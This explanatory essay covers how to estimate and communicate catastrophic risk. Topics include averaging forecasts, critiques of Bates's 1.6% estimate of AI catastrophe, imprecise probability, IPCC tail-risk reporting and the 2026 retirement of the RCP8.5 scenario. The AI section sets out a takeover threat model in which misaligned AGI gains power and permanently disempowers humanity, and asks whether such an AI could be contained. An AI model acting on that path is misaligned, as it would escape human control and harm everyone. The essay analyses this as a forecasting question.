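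The geometric mean of odds makes more sense for combining several people's opinions about one event. Each opinion is then a noisy reading of the evidence, and evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, which this method averages on. It also gives a confidently low forecast as much influence as a confidently high one. One commenter on Bates's essay called it a good default for pooling forecasts from people of similar competence, but acknowledged exceptions and noted that the philosopher Toby Ord had objected to it.

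Another commenter, who worked at the FTX Foundation, suggested pooling the experts' raw estimates geometrically, working through the remaining uncertainty as a distribution, and then taking the arithmetic mean of that distribution before placing a bet. His example was a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average and he would take it. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of about 9%, and anyone who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

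### Dissolving AI risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* shows how much can depend on this choice. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund. The fund estimated a 15% chance that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe once people had invented artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person in all areas), while Bates estimated 1.6%.

Bates adapted Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 six-step model to the contest's question. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how likely each step was, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Fourteen described themselves as experts to some degree.

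| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 57.0% |
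| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six steps | 18.7% |

Bates added the third step to exclude deliberate misuse, because the contest asked about AI escaping control. When he asked for the overall probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%, close to the product of the steps.

He then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. He summarised them with the geometric mean of odds, which gave 1.6%. The commenter from the FTX Foundation calculated that the arithmetic mean of the same results was 9.65%.

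Bates attributes the low figure to multiplying chains of probabilities. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% leave a risk of about 1%, and a final step at 100% cannot raise it. That is true of any one chain, but it doesn't lower the average over all of them. If two steps are each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their arithmetic mean is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%, while their median is 9% and their geometric mean of odds is 12.5%.

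If the steps are independent, uncertainty about them doesn't change the arithmetic mean. Yet the simulations averaged 9.65%, not 18.7%. A commenter noticed that the "average answers" in Bates's table were geometric means of odds, and that ordinary averages would be lower.

Another objection is that the figures are inconsistent. The online version of the essay gives a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the total risk, so anyone who accepts the 7.6% figure cannot also accept a total of 1.6%.

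Bates borrowed his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained 10 billion civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but it would be no surprise to find none. The average is a poor guide there because the question is whether any civilisations exist. A commenter replied that this does not apply to probabilities. If the coin decided between a 3% and a 33% risk of extinction, the overall risk would be 18%.

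#### What else the 1.6% assumes

The simulations draw each answer independently, although someone who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the next. In the two-step example, if the two steps were always either both 10% or both 90%, the average risk would be 41% instead of 25%. Bates himself calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

Bates's model also has only one path to catastrophe, and every step on it must happen. A commenter argued that a long chain of steps gives too low a total, because people estimating each step drift towards 50% to avoid feeling overconfident and forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. A model that asked about many separate routes to disaster would be biased the other way. Bates agreed that the risk of AI going badly in some way was substantially higher than 1.6%. He also notes that his model assumes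 only one AGI is ever built, so containing it ends the danger.

The survey answers may also differ because respondents disagree. If a quarter of them call a step almost impossible, that doesn't mean there is a one-in-four chance that it is.

Bates conceded most of the argument about averages. He only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and thought any single number was a poor substitute for the distribution. He compared relying on an average to selling trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per person. He advised preparing separate plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and spending far more on discovering which one we live in. The most informative question in his model was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. The objections to the 1.6% don't undermine this advice, since learning which world we live in is very valuable whichever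 average is right.

### Can ignorance be a number?

Everything so far assumes that the forecaster has some probability for each possible world. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts this holds for AI and extinction. According to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she thinks forecasts disagree so much "because we are clueless", and that we can learn little about the world from them.

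The best-known argument that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow", which has exactly 60 winning balls, than on "red or yellow". Yellow wins in both of these last two bets, so preferring "black or yellow" makes sense only if black is more likely than red, while preferring red to black makes sense only if red is more likely, and no single set of probabilities fits both choices.

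Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. Some consider it a mistake, like a visual illusion. Others think it is reasonable, and that someone with thin evidence should hold a range of probabilities, known as an imprecise probability, without averaging it into a single number. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each option by the least favourable probability in the range.

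An upper bound matters even for a single decision. Suppose a precaution costs $15 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster. One estimate of the disaster's probability is 1% and another is 19%. Someone who averages them to 10% expects to lose $10 billion without the precaution and declines it. Someone who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses the 19% estimate, expects to lose $19 billion, and pays for the precaution.

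In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga raised an influential objection to stating a probability as a range. It involves two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But a person whose probability is "10 to 90%" can reject each bet when it is offered, because each loses $7.50 on average at one end of her range, and so miss the guaranteed gain. Defenders of imprecise probability reply that she would see the second bet coming and accept both. That works if she knows about both in advance, but people facing real decisions often don't.

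The ends of a range are no easier to justify than a single number. If the evidence can't distinguish 10% from 12%, it probably can't show that the range should stop at 19% instead of 25%. Widening the range to be safe eventually makes it run from 0 to 100%, which rules nothing out.

Ambiguity aversion does not always favour caution about AI, because the odds of disaster without advanced AI are also unknown. Bates mentions the possibility that slowing AI research leaves humanity without the cure for a deadly pandemic. Someone who judges every option by its worst probability has to judge delay that way too, and the answer depends on which range of probabilities is wider and which outcome is worse.

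Geoffrey Hinton calls such estimates wild guesses but gives one anyway. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Richard Chappell tries to derive a minimum figure from uncertainty. He argues that because nobody can be confident that superintelligence is more than a decade away, a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. A critic replied that any one decade out of all possible decades has only a very small chance of being the right one. Both start from ignorance but get different answers because they divide up the possibilities differently. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't produce a number, and anyone who gives one should say what else went into it.

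Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth than the high ones, which is already a rough judgment about probability. Anyone who has to make a decision also judges the probability at least roughly. Someone who approves the $5 billion project that might cause a $100 billion disaster, purely on expected cost, is treating the risk as below 5%, even if nobody writes the figure down.

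## Why did climate scientists say that the likely range was not enough?

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases to count. Climate scientists have temperature records, ice cores and dozens of computer models, but they too have argued about how to report the bad end of the range. Most of the argument concerned the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research for governments every six or seven years.

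IPCC authors use fixed terms for probabilities. These are the main ones:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Climate scientists usually give a "likely range" for an uncertain quantity, which they judge to have at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. There may therefore be a one-in-three chance that the value lies outside the range, which is too high to ignore if the result could be a disaster.

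Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, give an 18% chance that it exceeds 4.5 °C. If a third of the probability lay outside the likely range, split equally between the two ends, the chance of more than 4 °C would be only 17%. The 18% figure can be right only if the hot end has the larger share, which the range alone doesn't show.

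The verbal terms can also mislead. When researchers asked college students what "unlikely" meant for a hurricane reaching land, the most common answer was 1–10%, but the IPCC uses the word for probabilities up to 33%. The environmental scientist Jay Gulledge describes this result in a chapter of King, Schrag and colleagues' *Climate Change: A Risk Assessment* (2015). He worried that scientists understate severe outcomes when they are unsure, and that the public then discounts them further.

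### What is likely, and how bad could it be?

The IPCC has separate working groups for the physics of the climate, the effects of climate change on people and nature, and ways to cut emissions. Rowan Sutton, a lead author of the 2013 report by the physics group, Working Group I, argued that the group had left out half of what governments needed.

In *Climate science needs to take risk assessment much more seriously* (2019), Sutton wrote that decision makers facing a risk usually ask "what is likely?" and "how bad could it be?", two questions he took from King and colleagues. The IPCC's Working Group I had put nearly all its effort into the first, mainly by estimating likely ranges. When it mentioned the tail, it generally gave only a likelihood such as "very unlikely", which Sutton considered a clear hint that policymakers could ignore the tail.

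Sutton's example was the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north and keeps north-western Europe mild. The 2013 summary for policymakers called its collapse this century "very unlikely", which on the IPCC's scale allows a probability of up to 10%, but did not describe what a collapse would do. A finance minister can't tell from that sentence whether to spend a billion pounds on the danger or nothing. Sutton suggested keeping "very unlikely" and adding that a collapse would have very large effects on the climate around the North Atlantic within decades.

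Sutton thought the physicists had left out the consequences partly because they considered them Working Group II's business. But he thought it was the physicists' job to work out how much colder Europe would get or how far the sea would rise, and that Working Group II's specialists in farming and health needed those answers before they could start. The IPCC also planned each group's report separately and the joint summary only long afterwards.

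Another reason was the influence of weather forecasting on climate science. Forecasters can give reliable probabilities of rain tomorrow because they make thousands of forecasts and check them. Climate scientists can't check projections for the next century this way, and their models may all omit the same process. Sutton concluded that scientists would never be able to give precise probabilities for a particular amount of warming, though they could often set bounds. He also suspected that his colleagues feared being accused of scaremongering.

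He proposed that Working Group I describe a few "physically plausible high-impact scenarios". Each would have to fit all the available evidence and imply much worse effects than the likely range. One was a climate sensitivity of 6 °C, which would very likely take warming well above 2 °C by 2100 on every emissions path except the lowest. In 2018 he wanted each scenario to have an assessed likelihood, preferably stated no more precisely than "very unlikely". A year later he recommended sets of scenarios that would together span the uncertainty, without individual probabilities.

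### The 2015 risk assessment

King and colleagues' assessment began with a lunch in 2013, according to Simon Sharpe's *Looking Up at the Dam*. Sharpe, then a junior official at the British Foreign Office, asked a visiting Chinese adviser how well China's leaders understood the scale of climate risk. The adviser replied that they expected a small, gradual change that the country could adapt to.

Sharpe's colleagues told him nobody needed a new assessment because governments already accepted the science. Others said frightening people would make them give up. Sharpe thought this might be true of individuals, but that a government has no right to stop paying attention. He also looked for the thorough assessment that everyone assumed somebody had done. Insurers told him they wrote policies one year at a time, and Pentagon staff looked no more than 25 years ahead.

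The Foreign Office eventually commissioned the work, and Sharpe managed it. More than sixty experts from eleven countries contributed. They first asked what people would most want to avoid and then estimated how likely it was, whereas the usual practice was to estimate the most likely change and then work out its effects.

King and colleagues also found that the most dangerous levels of warming had been studied the least. Working Group II's 2014 summary mentioned 2 °C and 4 °C of warming more than 25 times each, 5 °C once, and nothing higher. Yet King and colleagues could not rule out more than 10 °C over the next few centuries on a very high emissions path.

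Gulledge attributed part of this caution to the way scientists treat mistakes. They commonly reject a finding if there is more than a 5% chance that it is a fluke, because they particularly want to avoid announcing something false. Risk managers worry more about missing a real danger. Trevor Maynard of the Lloyd's insurance market noticed that "conservative" has opposite meanings for scientists and insurers. A conservative scientist makes the smaller claim, while a conservative insurer sets aside more money than the best estimate requires.

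### Sharpe's boiling frog

In *Telling the boiling frog what he needs to know* (2019), Sharpe asked how a graph should present a danger that grows with time. The graph has to deal with probability, harm and time, but a simple curve can show only two of these, so whoever draws it must hold the third fixed.

| Held fixed | What the curve shows | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, usually the central estimate | Harm over time | Worse outcomes with a different probability, or after the last year shown |
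| The date, such as 2100 | Probability of each level of harm | Greater dangers at other dates |
| The level of harm | Probability of reaching it over time | Worse harms than the one chosen, and later dates |

Sharpe preferred to hold the level of harm fixed, because some levels have an obvious meaning and no particular year or probability does. For example, an earthquake engineer cares whether a building collapses, and a regulator cares whether an insurer goes bankrupt.

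He explained the difference with a frog in a pot of slowly heating water. If a science adviser tells the frog that the water will be 2 °C warmer in five minutes, give or take a degree or two, the frog may see no reason to move. If the adviser instead says that the chance of being boiled to death is 1% in five minutes, rising to 100% in twenty, the frog will probably jump out.

Climate change has no single threshold for disaster, but Sharpe thought scientists could use many narrower thresholds, such as the sea level that submerges an island, the heat that kills a crop, or a storm surge as high as Hurricane Sandy's. His most dramatic example was heat and humidity that people cannot survive, which one study had estimated would occur in parts of the world at about 7 °C above the late twentieth-century average. In King and colleagues' assessment, Jason Lowe and Dan Bernie of the British Met Office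 calculated the chance of passing 7 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. On the highest emissions path, the chance was very low in 2100, but it passed 50% during the following century and peaked at around 65% in the century after that.

A graph that stopped at 2100 would make this danger look negligible. However, the curve somewhat overstates the chance of reaching the deadly heat, because the two 7 °C thresholds are measured from baselines roughly half a degree apart. It also assumes very high emissions until about 2150, a path scientists have since dropped as implausible (Harvey, 2026, *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*).

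The other curves also depend heavily on the emissions path. Lowe and Bernie put the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 at close to 100% on the highest path, about 50% and 20% on the two middle ones, and a few per cent on the lowest. These probabilities depend on how much fossil fuel people decide to burn, just as the 2026 forecasting panel's figures for AI catastrophe depend on how fast AI progresses. That panel in effect followed Sharpe's advice by fixing a harm, the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and giving its probability by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

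IPCC reports rarely graphed probability over time. Sharpe counted roughly 26 figures in Working Group II's 2014 report that graphed harm over time, and only four that graphed probability over time. Two of those four used a threshold with a clear physical meaning, and both were about coral. In the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming, four of 17 relevant figures graphed probability over time, and one of them had a clear physical threshold.

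Sharpe found that the hardest part was agreeing at the start on what to avoid, because that is a question of values and no single group was responsible for asking it. Many thresholds also apply to only one place, which makes it difficult to calculate a worldwide total. For other thresholds, nobody can calculate a probability, so he suggested using words such as "possible" and "likely" and showing how these assessments change over time.

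### What the IPCC did in 2021

In its 2021 report, Working Group I explicitly addressed "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". Its treatment of the Atlantic circulation came close to what Sutton had asked for. The group had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, but this time it also described what a collapse would probably do, including weakening monsoons in Africa and Asia and making Europe drier.

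Climate scientists estimated that if emissions were very high, the average sea level would likely be 0.63 to 1.01 metres higher in 2100 than around 2005. They added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out", because they do not understand well enough how ice sheets break up. They had low confidence in these higher figures and gave them no probability.

Even the top of the likely range would be serious. King and colleagues estimated that a rise of 1 metre would make today's once-a-century flood about 40 times more likely in Shanghai, 200 times in New York and 1,000 times in Kolkata. New York would have such a flood about twice a year unless it raised its defences. The much higher figure matters to an engineer designing a barrier to last until 2150, but not to the owner of a beach café that will need rebuilding in ten years anyway.

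The engineer learns from the 2 metre statement that the evidence does not exclude such a rise, but not whether the chance is one in ten or one in a thousand. In *A Climate Science Toolkit for High Impact-Low Likelihood Climate Risks* (2023), Wood, Crucifix and colleagues, including Sutton and Sharpe, argued that the IPCC should assess such dangers specifically in its next round of reports. They recommended more work on scenarios, early warning and monitoring.

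### Worst cases for one country

Arnell, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *High-Impact Low-Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK*, did roughly what Sutton had proposed for the IPCC, but for Britain. They based six scenarios for the period to 2100 on observations, models and theory, and wrote another set for extreme months and seasons. In a very wet month, for example, Britain might get two and a half to three times its average rainfall.

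Britain gets colder in three of the six long-term scenarios. A volcanic eruption on the scale of Tambora in 1815 cools the country by up to 2.5 °C for a few years. By 2100, changes in Arctic warming lower winter temperatures by 1.5 °C. If the Atlantic overturning circulation collapses from 2030, Britain is 5 to 6 °C colder by 2050 than it would otherwise have been, and summer rainfall falls by 25 to 35%. The IPCC's 2013 summary left out these consequences, and a planner who only extended the likely range of warming upwards would miss them.

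In another scenario, ice sheets in Greenland and Antarctica break up quickly and the sea around Britain rises by up to 2.2 metres by 2100. In the National Centre for Atmospheric Science's *Climate scientists explain*, Ed Hawkins, one of the scientists, said that flood defences and energy grids could fail under conditions "beyond their design criteria" if such outcomes were not considered.

Arnell and colleagues assigned no likelihoods to the scenarios because they thought the uncertainty was too deep, and described them only as physically plausible. An engineer can use the scenarios to check whether a sea wall would survive, but not to decide whether a higher wall is worth the money, because that depends on how likely the scenarios are.

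### A bad outcome at 2 °C

IPCC authors have often illustrated the worst case by averaging many climate models at 3 or 4 °C of warming. Maynard explains the danger of averaging with a story about three policymakers who can't swim and want to wade across a river. One model places the deep water near the west bank, another in the middle, and a third near the east bank. Their adviser averages the three, finds no deep water anywhere, and tells them to cross, even though every model showed deep water somewhere on the way.

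Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes*, examined how much climate models differ at a fixed 2 °C of warming. They chose regions that matter for a human concern such as food, in that case the main areas growing maize, wheat, soybeans and rice. For each model, they calculated the average change in the relevant hazard across those regions, giving larger areas more weight. They then ranked the models by this average and called roughly the top tenth the worst cases.

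The results for drought varied most. The definition of drought set its frequency before industrialisation at one year in five. At 2 °C, some models showed almost no change, while others showed drought across the crop regions in more than 70% of years. Ten of the 42 models gave a worse result at 2 °C than the average of the models at 4 °C. For the heaviest five-day rainfall of the year in populated areas, the models' increases at 2 °C ranged from 4% to 15%, and the worst model exceeded the average at 3 °C. Four models at 2 °C also exceeded the 3 °C average for dangerous fire weather in forests.

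Combining the worst model result for each place into one map would be wrong because no single model produces that combination. Bevacqua and colleagues found that doing so widened the worldwide range by 80 to 290%. They also found that the worst cases for their five concerns were unlikely to coincide, although several drought-sensitive industries could suffer together.

Research groups built these models for their own purposes, not as a random sample of possible climates, so ten models out of 42 does not mean a 24% chance. All 42 could be too mild or too severe. Bevacqua and colleagues acknowledged that scientists still had to check whether the physics in the extreme models was believable. Most of the spread came from differences between models rather than natural variation, so better models might narrow it.

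The comparison also makes 4 °C look less harmful than it should. A scientist named Franzke pointed out in Live Science's *Extreme wildfires, droughts and storms could happen even under moderate global warming* that the study compares extremes at 2 °C with averages at 3 and 4 °C. A government choosing between 2 °C and 4 °C would want to see the worst tenth at 4 °C as well. The study does show that a temperature target is an unreliable guide to harm, at least for droughts, but hazards that depend mainly on temperature varied much less between models.

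### Climate Endgame

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and ten colleagues argued that their field had neglected the worst outcomes. They called for a research programme on whether climate change could cause worldwide social collapse or even human extinction. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of 25% of the world's people together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, over years or decades.

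Climate scientists gave several reasons to think that climate change could be catastrophic. It contributed to the fall of some past societies and to all five mass extinctions in the fossil record. It could also cause wars, or strike a world already struggling to recover from something else. They also feared that economic damage, loss of land and shortages of food and water could build on one another until systems break down in many countries at once. Damage can also rise steeply with temperature. They reported that the yearly chance of production losses above 10% in the four largest maize-growing regions goes from 7% at 2 °C to 86% at 4 °C.

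Kemp and his colleagues did not claim to know the probability of catastrophe. Kemp told the Associated Press that he thought extinction within a century was highly unlikely, but that even a 1% chance of a global catastrophe would be far too high. In the same article, *Chances of climate catastrophe are ignored, scientists say*, Borenstein (2022) reported mixed reactions from outside experts. Kim Cobb, a climate scientist at Brown University, said that talk of extinction was not an effective way to communicate because people tend to dismiss it as doom-mongering. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather supported studying such catastrophes, as long as nobody mistakes the worst case for the most likely one. He had previously criticised colleagues for using emissions scenarios that no longer matched where the world was heading.

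Tim Lenton, one of Kemp's co-authors, compared the research to aircraft safety. Planes nearly always land safely because engineers have studied in detail how they might crash. He added that the research might show that some of the worst scenarios are impossible, in which case "we should all cheer up a bit". Cobb's objection is about how to talk to the public, so it isn't a reason to leave the probability of a catastrophe unstudied.

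### Which worst cases are plausible?

If scientists can't give a probability for a worst case, they need another way to judge whether it is plausible. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, thought that physical evidence could rule out many worst cases. He rejected the idea that a sudden release of Arctic methane would soon transform the climate. There isn't enough methane, and the Arctic has been warmer than today in the past without any such release. He also dismissed an instant freeze like the one in *The Day After Tomorrow*. He thought that publication in a scientific journal does not by itself make a scenario plausible.

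Scientists can also fail to predict an outcome at all, as happened with the Antarctic ozone hole. Chemists knew of the reactions that caused it but had thought them unimportant and left them out of their calculations. Scientists can rule out a scenario most reliably when they have a physical reason why it cannot happen. This is hard to do for ice sheets because they don't understand the relevant physics.

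Schmidt doubted that scientists were censoring themselves about dire outcomes. He pointed to colleagues who had made dramatic predictions, some of them wrong, about vanishing sea ice and sudden cooling. A reply under the article, signed "stefan", agreed with most of it but disputed this point. He wrote that scientists who make bold claims risk ridicule, and that writing by consensus favours whatever most of the authors can accept. Gulledge had some evidence for stefan's view. In 2009, scientists updated the IPCC's 2001 assessment of five broad types of climate risk and judged all five to be more sensitive to warming. That is suggestive, but a single revision could also be chance.

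Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had left her university post and ran a forecasting company, suggested a more formal test. *Climate Change: What's the Worst Case?* (2019) separated conceivable, possible and plausible worst cases. A plausible worst case may contain at most one "borderline implausible" assumption, meaning one whose plausibility experts dispute. Curry published the paper on her own website after a journal rejected a shorter version, which one reviewer feared unscrupulous people would use to discredit climate science.

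By her rule, the plausible worst case for sea level in 2100 is a rise of 1.1 to 1.6 metres. Higher estimates need several disputed assumptions at once, though she did not think anyone should call them impossible. The published figures compare as follows:

| Estimate for 2100 | Sea-level rise | Probability given |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC 2021, very high emissions, likely range | 0.63–1.01 m | At least 66% |
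| IPCC 2021, very high emissions, beyond the likely range | Approaching 2 m | None |
| Curry, plausible worst case | 1.1–1.6 m | None |
| Arnell and colleagues, coast of Britain | Up to 2.2 m | None |

The figures start from slightly different dates, and the last covers only one country's coast. But most of the disagreement is about how many unlikely things to assume at once.

Curry's test amounts to an unstated probability cut-off, and what it excludes depends on how an analyst divides a scenario into assumptions. Suppose experts give each of two disputed assumptions a 30% chance, and the two are independent. The test excludes a scenario that needs both, which has a 9% chance, but passes a scenario with a single disputed assumption even if its chance is only 1%. If one process in the ice would make both assumptions true, the pair might be nearly as likely as either alone, and the scenario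 would pass if the analyst described them as one assumption.

Curry also argued that scientific assessments understate the tails and that public debate then exaggerates them. Hausfather's warning applies to the exaggeration. People can easily repeat a worst case as a forecast when it is published without a probability.

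## What happens when a worst case or a danger threshold is revised?

RCP8.5 is the best-known example of a worst case mistaken for a forecast. It was the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that climate modellers adopted for the IPCC's 2013 report, and hundreds of later papers called it "business as usual". In April 2026 the scientists who design these pathways judged emissions that high to be implausible and published a much lower maximum. Politicians hostile to climate policy said the science had been wrong. Over the same period, though, scientists had been lowering their estimates of how much warming it takes to cause severe harm.

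### What the highest scenario assumed

RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and the 8.5 in RCP8.5 is the extra heat the planet would be trapping in 2100, in watts per square metre. Some people mistake it for a temperature, as *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) points out. The IPCC's best estimate of warming under RCP8.5 was 4.3 °C by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4 °C.

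*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a world of 12 billion people whose incomes grow slowly and whose governments adopt no climate policy. Countries trade little energy or technology and rely on their own fuel. The energy needed per dollar of output falls by 0.5% a year, half the historical rate, so after a century the same output takes about 65% more energy than it would on the old trend. Renewables barely get cheaper. Total energy demand almost triples, coal use grows almost tenfold, and factories turn coal into liquid fuel as cheap oil runs short.

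The successor, SSP5-8.5, dates from 2017, and the IPCC used it in its 2021 report. It reaches the same 8.5 from nearly opposite assumptions. Population peaks around 2050 and then shrinks, while a very fast-growing economy runs on fossil fuels and burns 6.5 times as much coal in 2100 as the world did in the late 2010s. Of the modellers' five storylines about population, wealth and technology, only this one could produce emissions that high.

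### How it became "business as usual"

The IPCC wanted a few pathways that spanned the published research, and climate modellers needed them quickly. Economists and energy modellers agreed to supply the pathways first and the storylines behind them later. The storylines arrived about five years late (Hausfather 2019, *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*). RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so in the meantime researchers who wanted to show what climate policy would achieve used it as the baseline. The designers had warned against this in 2010, because each pathway rested on different assumptions about population and technology.

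Riahi and colleagues had also called RCP8.5 a "relatively conservative business as usual case". They meant that it was at the pessimistic end of the no-policy scenarios, and Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. "Business as usual" can mean a world with no climate policy or the future to expect. In 2021 the prominent scientists Chris Field and Marcia McNutt defended the label as "100% accurate" in the no-policy sense. Pielke's *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead* (2026) quotes their defence to argue against it.

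RCP8.5 lay at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios that researchers had published by 2011. That doesn't mean it had a 10% chance of being reached or exceeded, because published scenarios, like climate models, aren't a random sample. Probability estimates varied widely. Energy experts in one survey gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance even if governments adopted no climate policy. A study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus estimated a 35% chance of emissions above it.

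RCP8.5 looked more believable when it was new, because global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%. Emissions growth then flattened, and over the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two medium pathways. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that the return to coal that RCP8.5 assumed was "exceptionally unlikely".

*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) disputed that the scenario was obsolete, reporting that total historical emissions were within 1% of the pathway and that it remained the best match up to mid-century. But pathways that start from the same point take decades to separate, so agreement in 2020 was weak evidence about 2100, when RCP8.5 differs most from the other pathways.

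Misuse spread beyond universities. Gavin Schmidt (2026) writes in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* that consultants and banks treated the later set of projections as predictions, and that people planning for climate change often assumed one particular pathway was the most likely.

### The scenarios of 2026

Every six or seven years, climate modelling centres around the world run the same experiments to compare results, as part of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven scenarios for the new round in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged the emissions in the SSP5-8.5 scenario implausible because renewables had become cheap, governments had adopted some climate policies, and recent emissions had been lower than the scenario assumed.

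The new maximum is called "High", and its designers wanted emissions "as high as plausible". In it, governments abandon their climate policies, countries put up trade barriers, and clean energy stops getting cheaper, perhaps because minerals for batteries and solar panels run short. The world still burns far more fossil fuel than the reserves companies can profitably extract today, though less than geologists estimate is in the ground.

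Van Vuuren and colleagues defined a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood" but did not say what counts as negligible. They gave no probabilities, because such estimates depend on judgments that researchers in their field do not agree on. They expected the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between and acknowledged that the future might fall outside the set.

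They also retired the old best case because emissions had not fallen in the 2020s as it required. In the lowest new scenario, warming passes 1.5 °C, peaks at around 1.8 °C and returns to about 1.6 °C by 2100.

The table compares the old and new maximums, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. The fossil fuel totals come from Pielke's *The Retreat Continues* (2026), and most of the other figures from Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026).

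| | SSP5-8.5 | High, April 2026 draft | High, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel emissions to 2100 | 7,380 | 4,349 | 3,438 |
| Emissions including land use, 2024–2100 | About 7,600 | – | 3,820 |
| Emissions in the year 2100 | About 126 | – | 55 |
| Central estimate of warming in 2100 | 4.6 °C | Almost 3.5 °C | 3.3 °C |

The April draft cut fossil fuel emissions by 41%. Roger Pielke, a political scientist and long-standing critic of RCP8.5, compared the final versions in July and found that the cut had reached 53%, which lowered the maximum by another fifth.

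The second cut hardly changed the expected warming. The draft's 3.5 °C and September's 3.3 °C come from separate calculations, and in *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster had already calculated about 3.3 °C from the draft.

### Why warming could still exceed 4 °C

Projections of warming depend on how much carbon dioxide builds up in the air for a given level of emissions, and on how much warming it causes. Both are uncertain. Warmer soils and thawing permafrost may release more carbon, and the climate may be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the best estimate. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives both as reasons warming could still pass 4 °C by 2100 if emissions follow the High scenario.

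Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through 841 versions of one simple climate model, each consistent with past warming and the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity. For the old SSP5-8.5 scenario, the median was 4.6 °C and the 95th percentile 6.2 °C. For the new High scenario, they were 3.3 °C and 4.4 °C. Both 95th percentiles are about a third above the median. The revision lowered the assumed emissions but did not reduce the proportional uncertainty about how the climate will respond.

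High has a 95th percentile of 4.4 °C in 2100, so its chance of exceeding 4 °C by then must be more than 5%. A lognormal curve through the two High figures gives a chance of about 14%. By 2150 the chance is about 60%, with a 20% chance of more than 5 °C. Under "Medium", in which governments keep the policies they had in 2025, the chance of exceeding 4 °C is about 3% by 2100 and 25% by 2150. Much of the old danger has moved to a later date, since High reaches roughly the warming once projected for 2100 around 2150.

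Even these ranges may be too narrow. In earlier rounds, every climate model received the same carbon dioxide concentrations, so the results left out differences between models in how much carbon the land and sea absorb. When researchers gave models the emissions behind RCP8.5 instead, carbon dioxide ended 44 parts per million higher on average, and radiative forcing was about 8.75 watts per square metre instead of 8.5. Most models in the new round will work from emissions, which Van Vuuren and colleagues expect may widen the range of results. The upper end for a given scenario could therefore rise when the full simulations are finished.

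### A fall of 0.7 °C or 1.7 °C?

SSP5-8.5, the old worst case, leads to 4.6 °C of warming by 2100, and Medium, a new middle case, leads to 2.9 °C. The 1.7 °C difference doesn't measure how much warming the world has avoided, because the old worst case was never what scientists expected.

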